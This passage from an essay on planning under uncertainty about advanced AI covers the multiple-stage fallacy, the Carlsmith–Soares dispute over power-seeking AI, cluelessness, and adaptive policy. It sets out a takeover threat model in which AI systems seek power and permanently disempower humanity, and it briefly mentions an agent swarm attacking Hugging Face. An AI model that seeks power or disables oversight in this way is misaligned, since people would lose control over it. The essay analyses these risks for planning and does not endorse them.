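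Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge by scenarios favour a plan's success, because success consists of likely steps, whereas the plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Suppose again that a plan has six steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success. The chance that it breaks down is 20% at the first step, 16% at the second, 13% at the third and so on down to 7% at the sixth, and the chance that it succeeds is 26%. Success is the most likely of these seven outcomes, even though failure is almost three times as likely overall. A planner who imagines only the most likely course of events will therefore imagine the plan working.

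Tversky and Kahneman chose their questions to provoke errors, and they say their results don't measure how common the errors are in general. The error rate also depends heavily on wording. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasized such results and argued that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A planner can use this method by imagining 100 worlds where the plan begins and counting how many are left after each step.

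Detail is not always a bad sign in a plan. The conjunction rule applies to the chance that everything in the plan happens as written. The chance of reaching the goal can be higher, and working out the details may raise it. For example, a climber with a detailed route is unlikely to follow it exactly, but is more likely to reach the summit than a climber with no route.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

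In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination:

1. The free-for-all among many candidates
2. Heightened scrutiny
3. The first votes, in Iowa and New Hampshire
4. The winnowing of the field
5. The accumulation of delegates
6. The endgame at the party's convention

Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages, and multiplying those chances gives 0.5^6, or about 2%. Others were at least as dismissive at the time. On a podcast that month, according to Gizmodo, Silver said 2%, a BuzzFeed journalist said 0% and Silver's colleague Harry Enten said "negative 10 per cent".

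Trump won the nomination. Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider reports in *Nate Silver*. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how someone can make almost anything look improbable, including things that actually happen, by dividing it into enough stages. Several mistakes contribute to this:

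- People multiply the chances that the stages seem to have today, instead of the chance of each stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded.
- Even people who know this rule don't change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.
- Some stages turn out to be unnecessary because there is another route. Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention.
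- People prefer middling probabilities such as 50% or 70%, so each extra stage lowers the total. A motivated sceptic is tempted to add more.

As Arbital concedes, one upset doesn't prove that Silver's 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. His estimate for the later stages was more clearly wrong. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75%.

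A low first estimate and a high later one could both be reasonable. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weaker one, with a 45% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as Silver thought, and his chance of passing all six is about 8%. But a weaker candidate would probably have failed by the fourth stage, so after four successes Trump is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of winning the nomination has risen to 68%.

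The formula for multiplying stages is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it and from stages that aren't really necessary. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he concludes that people should stop multiplying stages. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method with his own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. He wanted the answer to be yes, and before doing the calculation he chose the probability at which he would sign up, but the result fell below it. He argues that listing stages makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

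Splitting a step in two is a simple test for one of these mistakes, because it shouldn't change the plan's overall chance of success. If a step has a 0.8 chance and someone splits it into two equally difficult parts, each part needs a chance of about 0.89. Anyone who gives both parts 0.8 has lowered the plan's chance merely by describing it in more detail.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

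The success of different steps in a survival plan often depends on the same causes. A government capable of passing a good law on AI is probably also better at negotiating a treaty and running inspections. Suppose a plan has six steps, and governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each step has a 98% chance of success if they are competent and a 62% chance if they are not, which averages to 80%. The whole plan then has an 89% chance of success (0.98^6) if governments are competent and a 6% chance (0.62^6) if they are not. The average of these is 47%, compared with 26% if the steps were independent.

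The next table shows where the difference comes from. Each success is evidence that governments are competent, which raises the chance that the next step will succeed.

| Step | Chance, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% |
| 3 | 88% | 59% |
| 4 | 91% | 54% |
| 5 | 93% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 47% |

Success at one step can also make later steps harder. If a pause in AI development prevents every accident, voters may stop worrying and politicians may let the pause lapse. If six steps each have an 80% chance of success when considered separately, the chance that all six succeed could in principle be anywhere from zero to 80%, so a planner who has only estimated the steps one at a time knows very little about the whole plan's chances.

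A second plan raises the overall chance of success if it can succeed where the first one fails. If two independent plans each have a 26% chance of success, both fail with a chance of 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, so at least one succeeds about 45% of the time. Backups for single steps can help even more. If each of the six steps has two independent methods, each with an 80% chance of success, a step fails only 4% of the time, and the plan succeeds with a chance of 0.96^6, or about 78%. But this works only if planners can switch methods at one step without disrupting the others.

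The common causes that raise one plan's chance of success also make its backups less valuable. In the example with competent and incompetent governments, adding a second plan with the same chances raises the overall chance of success only from 47% to 55%, because incompetent governments would probably ruin both plans. If the two plans were independent, the second would raise it to 72%. A treaty and a deterrence scheme that both rely on the same inspectors to find secret data centres are therefore less useful as backups for each other than they seem.

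*Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which people overrate their chances by listing alternatives. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one works. People reluctant to say "almost zero" can easily give 5% to a route that has hardly any chance, which makes the total too high.

### The same arithmetic applied to disaster

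If having many steps makes a survival plan doubtful, it makes a disaster that needs many steps equally doubtful. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and gave his own quick estimates.

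| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
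| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also called his 5% estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, though he would have added only a percentage point or two for this. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

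Soares suspected that the number of premises had produced much of the result. A person who wants to look reasonably uncertain gives each step about 50%, so six steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. He had also offered a version with three premises that gave about 5%, but the agreement is a weak check because he had tried to make the two versions match. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

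Carlsmith replied that some claims do need several separate things to happen. For example, the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and dividing it into parts helps people see why. He thought the skill lay in finding an argument's real divisions. If one hidden factor would make many steps succeed, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, that factor should be its own premise.

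Soares then showed how easily the same method gives the opposite answer. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not Soares's own estimates, and get a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for example if competent researchers had only 15 years. He is right, but Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about sceptical estimates of disaster. Moderate numbers can make the chance of catastrophe look like 5% or 77.5%, depending on whether the writer divides disaster or survival into steps.

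The dispute continued after Soares and Yudkowsky published their book. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities of failure (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He knew about the fallacy and said he had estimated each probability assuming the earlier failures had happened.

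Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that saying so isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance of making AI safe, and gave more advanced methods the same 70% chance if ordinary training failed. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than people had hoped, so the advanced methods should look less promising than before. To show that combining probabilities this way can also exaggerate danger, Harms imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years. Together those figures imply a 63% chance of extinction, though each sounds cautious on its own.

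Despite these problems, multiplying the probabilities helps show where people disagree. If Carlsmith had used Soares's figures for just the third and fifth premises, his total would have risen from 5% to 27%. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive, and whether an AI disaster that costs a trillion dollars would stop there. On the second point, Soares argued that few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this and was considering making the two premises more closely related.

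### When poor odds are good enough

Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps can show that the plan is fragile and where it is weakest. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fourth has a 30% chance, the plan succeeds about 22% of the time. Making one of the strong steps certain raises this to 24%, whereas raising the weak step to 40% raises it to 29%. A survival roadmap that describes its technical work in detail but gives one line to an unlikely treaty may focus on the wrong steps.

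But a plan with a low chance of success can still be justified if the alternatives are worse. A patient might sensibly accept an operation that works 26% of the time if the disease is otherwise almost always fatal, but not if they would probably recover without it.

The decision also depends on what happens if the plan breaks down halfway. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving with no plan and is certain to survive if it completes a plan that works 26% of the time. Let q be the chance of surviving after the plan breaks down. With the plan, the chance of survival is

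0.26 + 0.74q

If a failed plan leaves people no worse off, q is 50% and the total is 63%. If failure is so damaging that q falls to 20%, the total is 41% and not starting is the better choice. Starting and not starting are equally good when q is about 32%. So a plan can be worth trying even if it usually fails and does some harm when it fails.

Some goals can't be partly achieved. Soares argued that working out 90% of how a molecular machine would operate doesn't give anyone a machine with 90% of the impact. Carlsmith countered that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then steadily improved. Soares replied that getting 90% of the way to a technology that could save the world might let people do many useful things but would not "90%-save the world". Survival plans include some steps that are useful even if the plan is never completed, and others that aren't. Governments could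 use a reliable record of where advanced chips are to investigate an accident, even if no treaty followed. But if only the careful companies agreed to stop work, the careless ones could take the lead.

Planners can sometimes reduce this danger by reordering the steps. If two countries intend to set up inspections and give up their most powerful data centres, the chance of completing both steps may be the same whichever comes first. But if they start with the inspections and the agreement collapses, each country knows more about the other's projects and still has its data centres. If one country gives up its data centres first and the inspections never begin, it has lost its lead and can't tell whether its rival kept the bargain.

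## Whether a step helps or harms

Multiplying the chances of a plan's steps assumes that each completed step brings survival closer, but people can carry out a step perfectly and still make things worse. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers began replacing poisonous gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. This made kitchens safer, but in 1974 two chemists warned that the new gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

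In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate how their actions would affect that world.

Someone convinced that the far side is wholly unpredictable can conclude from this remark that planning for it is pointless, while someone convinced that planning isn't pointless can conclude that the far side must be partly predictable. Bostrom drew the second conclusion, but he also gave examples of things he thought people could predict, such as a superintelligence spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He was right to give examples, because a belief isn't any less likely to be true just because it would make planning pointless.

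Predicting some features of the future is not enough for a planner, who also needs to know whether a step helps or harms. Someone who knows how fast a superintelligence will spread through space still doesn't know whether signing a treaty on computer chips today makes human survival more or less likely. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate grounds to say whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

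### The boy in the Danube

Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, told his successor that when they were both boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) to show how far an act's unforeseeable consequences can outweigh its foreseeable ones.

James Lenman built an argument on this in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

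1. Many acts affect which people will later exist, and such acts have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. The consequences people can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.
3. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether an act was right. They can hardly tell whether Hitler did wrong when he initiated the Holocaust.
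5. But he obviously did wrong, so consequentialism is false.

Rejecting consequentialism doesn't help someone who is planning for survival, since survival is a consequence. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) adds that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the problem affects nearly everyone.

Greaves thinks Lenman's worry is serious in some cases and harmless in others. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive different children as a result, who live whole lives that would not otherwise have happened. These effects don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is typically about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it is about 800 units from zero.

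Even so, in cases like this, which Greaves calls simple, the helper has no reason to hesitate. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that walking past would. The two possibilities get the same probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and helping is better because the old lady crosses safely.

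Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither side. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that its cover is red seems to be one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if the options are ten possible colours. Greaves replied that the principle needs limits but is clearly right when each story has an exact counterpart.

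In complex cases there is no such counterpart. We have some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same about the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments concern different things, such as pollution and invention, so we can't treat them as symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

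Survival plans involve both kinds of case. Moving a meeting on chip inspections from Tuesday to Wednesday will change who is born in the next century, but a diplomat can ignore this because the change is as likely to help as to harm. The diplomat does have to consider the possibility that inspections will frighten a rival into a secret project, because no matching possibility of benefit cancels it out.

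### A range that spans zero

Suppose a step will either improve humanity's prospects by 100 units or worsen them by 100 units. If p is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 100(2p − 1)

The expected value is +20 if p is 0.6 and −20 if p is 0.4. A planner who can say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore say only that the expected value is between −20 and +20.

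Mogensen argues that evidence is often too incomplete and contradictory to support a single probability, so a rational person may need a set of them. He pairs this with the maximality rule, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. In the example, neither taking the step nor leaving it alone beats the other, so the rule permits both.

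This is different from thinking that the options are equally good. If they were, a bonus of one unit would settle the choice. With the range, the bonus only changes the ends from −20 and +20 to −19 and +21, so the step could still help or harm. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. An increase to 40,000 would be slightly more evidence for a pause, but someone with no idea whether a pause helps should still have no idea.

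Mogensen doubts that anyone has good evidence that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction, including the risk from AI, are effective. The results would unfold over periods too long to observe, so people are left with intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where researchers can check them. He admits he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to leave open whether such work helps or harms. He is also inclined to believe the usual recommendations for doing good, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

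The maximality rule has the odd result that it can allow a person to pass up a sure gain. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, which can be illustrated with a chance of rain anywhere from 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But each bet would lose money on average at some probabilities in the range, so the rule allows a person to decline one and then the other. A planner who judges steps one at a time can make the same mistake by rejecting two steps that together would protect people whichever way things turn out.

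The rule also treats a range of 0.49 to 0.8 like a range of 0.4 to 0.6, although the first leans heavily towards helping. A discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether maximality is the only plausible rule and explores ways to learn more from a set of probabilities than whether they all agree. The obvious way is to weight some probabilities more than others. DiGiovanni replies that evidence that doesn't justify a single probability usually doesn't justify a single set of weights either. This reply is fair when the range is centred on 0.5, but much less convincing for 0.49 to 0.8, where nearly any weighting implies that the step is more likely to help than harm.

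### Possibilities nobody has listed

In 1930 nobody could have given a sensible probability that the new refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it. DiGiovanni and others call this kind of ignorance "unawareness". It is harder to handle than ordinary uncertainty because a planner can't weigh a possibility they haven't thought of.

*Brief notes on key limitations*, a critique of Mogensen, argues that even he downplays how uncertain people are, because he leaves out unknown "crucial considerations". These are facts or arguments that, if discovered, would reverse a judgment about what to do.

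A little algebra shows how much unawareness matters. Let q be the chance that a step helps if one of the listed possibilities comes about, and u the probability that something unlisted happens instead. If the planner has no idea how the step would turn out in the unlisted cases, its overall chance of helping lies between

(1 − u)q and (1 − u)q + u

With q at 0.6 and u at 0.25, the range is 0.45 to 0.70. The low end stays above 0.5 only if u is less than about 0.17. A planner looking past the arrival of superintelligence can hardly claim to have listed 83% of what might happen.

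The planner could treat the unlisted cases as Greaves treats the old lady's crossing and assume that the step helps in half of them. In the example, this gives an overall chance of 0.575, and the step looks good again. The assumption would be reasonable if the planner knew nothing about the unlisted cases. But people do know that large interventions in poorly understood systems often have bad side effects, and that feared technologies have sometimes turned out well. These lessons point in different directions but are not symmetrical, so this is a complex case too.

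### Does slowing AI down reduce the danger?

DiGiovanni's main example is a pause in AI development. He suggests it might be indeterminate whether a pause would help or harm, though he isn't confident that it is. Informed people do disagree about pausing.

The main argument for slowing down is that safety research and governments need time. This argument has more support now than when the open letter appeared in 2023 because, as Amodei points out, today's models are worth studying. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an unplanned demonstration of what a swarm of agents might do, and researchers could not have studied that behavior in the models of 2023.

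The main argument against a halt is that progress may build up during it and then arrive all at once. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, while researchers keep improving software at the recent rate of about threefold a year. When training resumes, the same chips can do nine times as much. Without the halt, developers would have reached that level on the same date, but in stages, and people could have studied the models in between.

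If the halt also slows software research, so that efficiency grows only about 1.7-fold a year, the stored gain is threefold. Developers then reach the ninefold level a year later than they otherwise would have. Whether the halt delays them therefore depends on how much research continues while the large runs are stopped.

Evidence is mixed on whether better algorithms would accumulate during a halt. If they mostly help the largest models, as evidence discussed by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, researchers may need large runs to find and use them, in which case few would accumulate. But a halt would give companies a strong reason to look for algorithms that work without more chips.

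Careful developers are more likely to respect a pause than careless ones, who could use the time to catch up. Washington and Beijing responded coolly to Amodei's proposal, which makes a one-sided slowdown more likely than a shared one. But the proposal's first steps leave companies free to keep training, which makes it easier for a careful company to take part without losing its lead.

Part of this disagreement disappears once people say exactly which step they mean. A planner who says it is unknown whether slowing AI would help or harm may not have specified the slowdown. "Slowing AI" could mean a 2023 halt to only the largest training runs, which Amodei thinks would have achieved little. It could also mean a rule requiring every leading developer to test a new model for three months before using it to build the next one. The rule would build up less delayed progress than the halt, because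 the models that people most need to study already exist and developers keep training others. The evidence seems to favour the rule, provided it binds most leading developers.

### Did founding safer companies speed up the race?

More detail helps less with the other dispute, because it concerns events that have already happened. Several leading AI companies were founded partly out of fear of AI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if Google didn't do it first, and later that year they and others founded OpenAI. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI.

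Critics say that each group thought the technology would be safer in its own hands than in those of the people already building it, and that each added a competitor. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot within a few months. By 2026 Anthropic was ahead in the race and probably improving its models faster than before. So Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safer, was partly responsible for the acceleration that Amodei warned about.

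Defenders answer that someone would have built the technology anyway, and that a careful company can influence others only if it is among the leaders. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In September 2023 the company published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies by May 2024. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. A small research institute probably could not have persuaded him to do this.

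Claude's delayed release supports both sides. A safety-minded company was willing to hold back a model, but this gained only a few months because OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn.

Suppose three ordinary companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of making it safe. A careful fourth company joins, with an equal chance of winning and an 80% chance of making it safe. If nothing else changes, the overall chance of a safe superintelligence rises from 50% to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 57.5%. But if the extra competition leaves less time for safety work and lowers every company's chance by 10 percentage points, the overall chance is 47.5%, and the careful company has made things worse. The two effects balance when competition lowers every company's chance by 7.5 points.

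Nobody can measure that harm to within a few points. The evidence may also be lopsided, since a hurried product launch makes the news, while an accident that careful engineers prevented usually leaves no trace. More than ten years after OpenAI's founding, people know a great deal about what happened but still disagree about whether founding it helped. To settle that, they would need to compare what happened with a history in which no one founded the company. A planner considering a similar step today has to judge whether it will help or harm without hindsight.

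### Whether the effects last

Greaves argues that the effects of an act don't fade over time, because even a trivial act changes who is born, and the number of people it affects grows with each generation. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart both suggested that effects do fade, which would let planners ignore the distant ones.

Some effects fade, however. When a large company goes bankrupt, others usually take over its customers, and thirty years later the economy may look much as it would have otherwise. If survival depends on similarly strong forces, the effects of a plan's small mistakes and small successes will probably fade too. That makes the plan less dangerous but gives no one a reason to adopt it.

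Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long an effect must last to justify working for the distant future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One pays for public health programmes, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other tries to reduce risks to civilization. In simplified notation, its expected value is

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

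Here p is how much the money raises the chance that civilization still exists 1,000 years from now, and v(t) is the value of one year of civilization at time t, where t is counted from that date. The rate r is the yearly chance of an event that cancels the difference the money made. For instance, a later catastrophe might end civilization, or another intelligent species might have replaced it anyway. The integral adds up the value of all later years, each reduced by the chance that such an event has already happened.

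If v stays constant and the future is long enough, the formula reduces to pv/r. Tarsney uses a deliberately cautious p of 2 × 10^−14, based on the small share of humanity's working hours that $1 million would buy. If ten billion people each enjoy a healthy year every year, the money adds 0.0002 expected healthy years annually, so its effect has to last about 50 million years on average to match the health programmes.

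In a version where civilization spreads through space, v grows roughly with the cube of time. According to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, published in *Synthese*, work on the distant future is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year. At that threshold, an effect lasts about 7,400 years on average.

The result depends heavily on p. Tarsney mentions another estimate of the effect of spending on extinction risk, which implies a p of at least 10^−7. With that figure, an effect has to last only ten years in the Earthbound version. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. He concludes that the case for working on the distant future looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits.

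A singularity in the next few decades would come before the model's starting date. If it wiped out most of what today's planners achieve, p would shrink. If it led to lock-in, r might become very small and early achievements might last almost indefinitely.

But the model can't help a planner who doesn't know whether a step helps or harms, because it assumes that p is positive. Tarsney defends the assumption by noting that nobody would choose an intervention to protect civilization without believing that it makes survival likelier. That is true, but this belief is what's in dispute. If p might be either 2 × 10^−14 or −2 × 10^−14, an effect that lasts twice as long can do twice as much good or twice as much harm, and the planner can't tell which from how long it lasts.

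### Best guesses and nearer targets

A common reply to cluelessness is that people can always make a best guess. They have to act eventually, and whatever they choose is a kind of bet. Soares, for example, has argued that even deciding to wait and gather information is part of the bet.

DiGiovanni answers that a choice doesn't reveal a belief about an act's total consequences. Someone who can't tell which of two acts is better for the far future can still choose on other grounds, such as a duty to stop a present injustice. People may be able to name a number if forced to, but he denies that it would describe their evidence better than a range would.

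In practice, a best guess often changes little. Suppose a step has an estimated 51% chance of helping, and would gain 100 units of value if it helps and lose 100 if it harms. Its expected value is 2 units, so it isn't worth taking if it requires resources worth more than that. The guess is also easy to overturn. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, grants that the unknown effects of an act probably outweigh the known ones but, as the title suggests, treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities.

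A fragile probability can be a good reason to investigate. Suppose a year of research is equally likely to move the 51% to 70% or to 32%. If the planner acts only after the good result, the expected value is half of 40 units, or 20, which is ten times the value of acting at once. Research therefore looks well worth doing, as long as the opportunity lasts a year. DiGiovanni warns that the research may settle only the easy questions. If the sign depends on how a superintelligence would behave, a year spent on chip inspections might leave the range still spanning zero.

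*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay that shares Lenman's title, makes the more modest reply that high stakes nobody can see don't undermine ordinary judgments about expected value. The MIT notes make a similar point, that a life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. This reasoning works well for Kühberger, who could see a drowning boy and had no information about what the boy would become. It works less well for someone who founds an AI company, because the reasons to expect harm are visible from the beginning.

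Planners can also try to keep people alive for the next ten or twenty years, rather than trying to improve all of history. Almost everyone alive wants this, and it preserves the chance to correct other mistakes. For many steps, the effect on near-term survival is much easier to judge than the total effect. It is hard to see how an emergency switch that a machine can't disable, or a stronger lock on a laboratory's most dangerous viruses, could do more harm than good over the next decade, though either might have strange consequences in the year 3000.

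Judging steps by near-term survival is the best of the replies, but it covers fewer steps than it seems to. The goal is clear, but the two sides in the disputes over slowing AI and founding companies mostly share it already and disagree about the means. The reply also sets aside longer-term outcomes that many planners care about, since people could survive the next twenty years and end up permanently under a tyranny. Adopting the nearer goal is therefore a choice about values as well as evidence.

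### Doing nothing

Doing nothing, like taking a step, has unknown consequences that stretch far into the future, so cluelessness about whether a step helps or harms is not a reason to prefer inaction. In the example with 100 units, if a step has an expected value between −20 and +20 compared with inaction, then inaction has the same range compared with the step.

Greaves describes people who give less to charity because they worry about unforeseen harm. But the money they keep also has unforeseen effects that spread through later generations, whether they spend it on a car or deposit it in a bank that lends it to someone else. Giving less therefore doesn't proportionally reduce their responsibility for an unknown future.

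Other reasons might still favour inaction. Many people think it's worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one. An act can also be harder to reverse than a delay. A government that dismantles its data centres would need years to rebuild them, but if it waits a year, it can still dismantle them later. But waiting keeps options open only if the rest of the world waits too. If AI companies train several new generations of models while a government considers whether to regulate them, rules that would have worked at the start may no longer work.

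Developing AI without a roadmap is also a policy with its own effects. Companies keep building larger models, governments react to accidents, and the first superintelligence arrives whenever someone manages to build it. No one has shown that this course is more likely to end well than a slowdown. Anyone who rejects a roadmap because its effects are unknown therefore needs another reason to prefer going without one.

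## Plans that do not depend on one forecast

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a situation or the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The worried and sceptical forecasters who worked together and still disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe were in this position. Planning for the most likely future requires someone to identify that future. A robust plan is meant to do acceptably across many possible futures, even if each of those futures has a different plan that would do better in it.

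### Stress-testing a plan

Long-term predictions have such a poor record that many policymakers stopped looking more than a few years ahead, according to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. (This is Steven Popper, not the philosopher Karl.) The three worked at RAND, an American policy research institute. Lempert and colleagues proposed to stop asking what the long-term future will bring and to ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. Their method, robust decision making, has four main steps:

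1. List the possible policies and decide what counts as success.
2. Run each policy through a computer model many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. Look for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those futures, and run it again.

Suppose a government wants outside experts to review AI systems often enough that software capability never doubles more than twice between reviews. Each review takes three months. The government tests its policies on the simple model of automated AI research, using four values of the returns parameter r and assuming the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows the year in which each policy first fails.

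| r | Review every year | Review after every doubling | Review after every doubling, and developers wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never | never |
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 1.2 | year 6 | year 9 | never |
| 1.9 | year 3 | year 4 | never |

Yearly reviews fail whenever r is above 1. Tying the reviews to doublings instead of the calendar gains more than two years if r is 1.2, but only a few months if r is 1.9, because the doublings soon come faster than the experts can work. The third policy passes every test, and the government didn't need to know r to find it.

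But every run assumed that all developers obey. If a company abroad ignores the rule, the third policy may fail too, and more runs of the same model would not reveal this. The number of failures also doesn't tell us how likely a policy is to fail. Yearly reviews fail in two of the four rows only because the table has two rows with r above 1.

Planners have used robust decision making for real decisions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of munitions that armed forces should buy, and found one strategy that performed well across a wide range of futures. The method suits the years before superintelligence arrives better than the years after, because nobody can model a world with superintelligence the way military planners can model the effects of munitions.

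Robust policies often include rules for how to change them. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a climate policy that ensures emissions fall but has a "safety valve" that relaxes the rules if the cuts become too expensive. Lempert (2015) lists such adaptive strategies among the method's main principles.

### Signposts and switching points

The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this idea further in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners using their method start from the point at which each policy stops meeting its goal. A dike that protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres might last until 2060 or 2110, depending on how fast the sea rises. The planners then draw the possible routes from one policy to the next, like lines on a metro map, and avoid early choices that would close off useful routes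 later.

Two things tell them when to change route. A signpost is something they monitor, such as the sea level. A switching point, which Haasnoot and colleagues call a trigger, is the value at which they act. It has to come before the old policy fails, because the next one takes time to build:

switching point = failure point − (rate of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose a new flood barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and the old one fails when the sea has risen 500 millimetres. The planners must start by the time the sea has risen 380 millimetres if it rises 4 millimetres a year, or 200 millimetres if it rises 10 millimetres a year.

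London's Thames Barrier opened about 30 years after the 1953 North Sea flood that prompted it. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan, *Thames Estuary 2100*, covers the rest of this century without committing to one forecast of sea level. The agency monitors a set of indicators and can bring work forward or put it off. In 2023 it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

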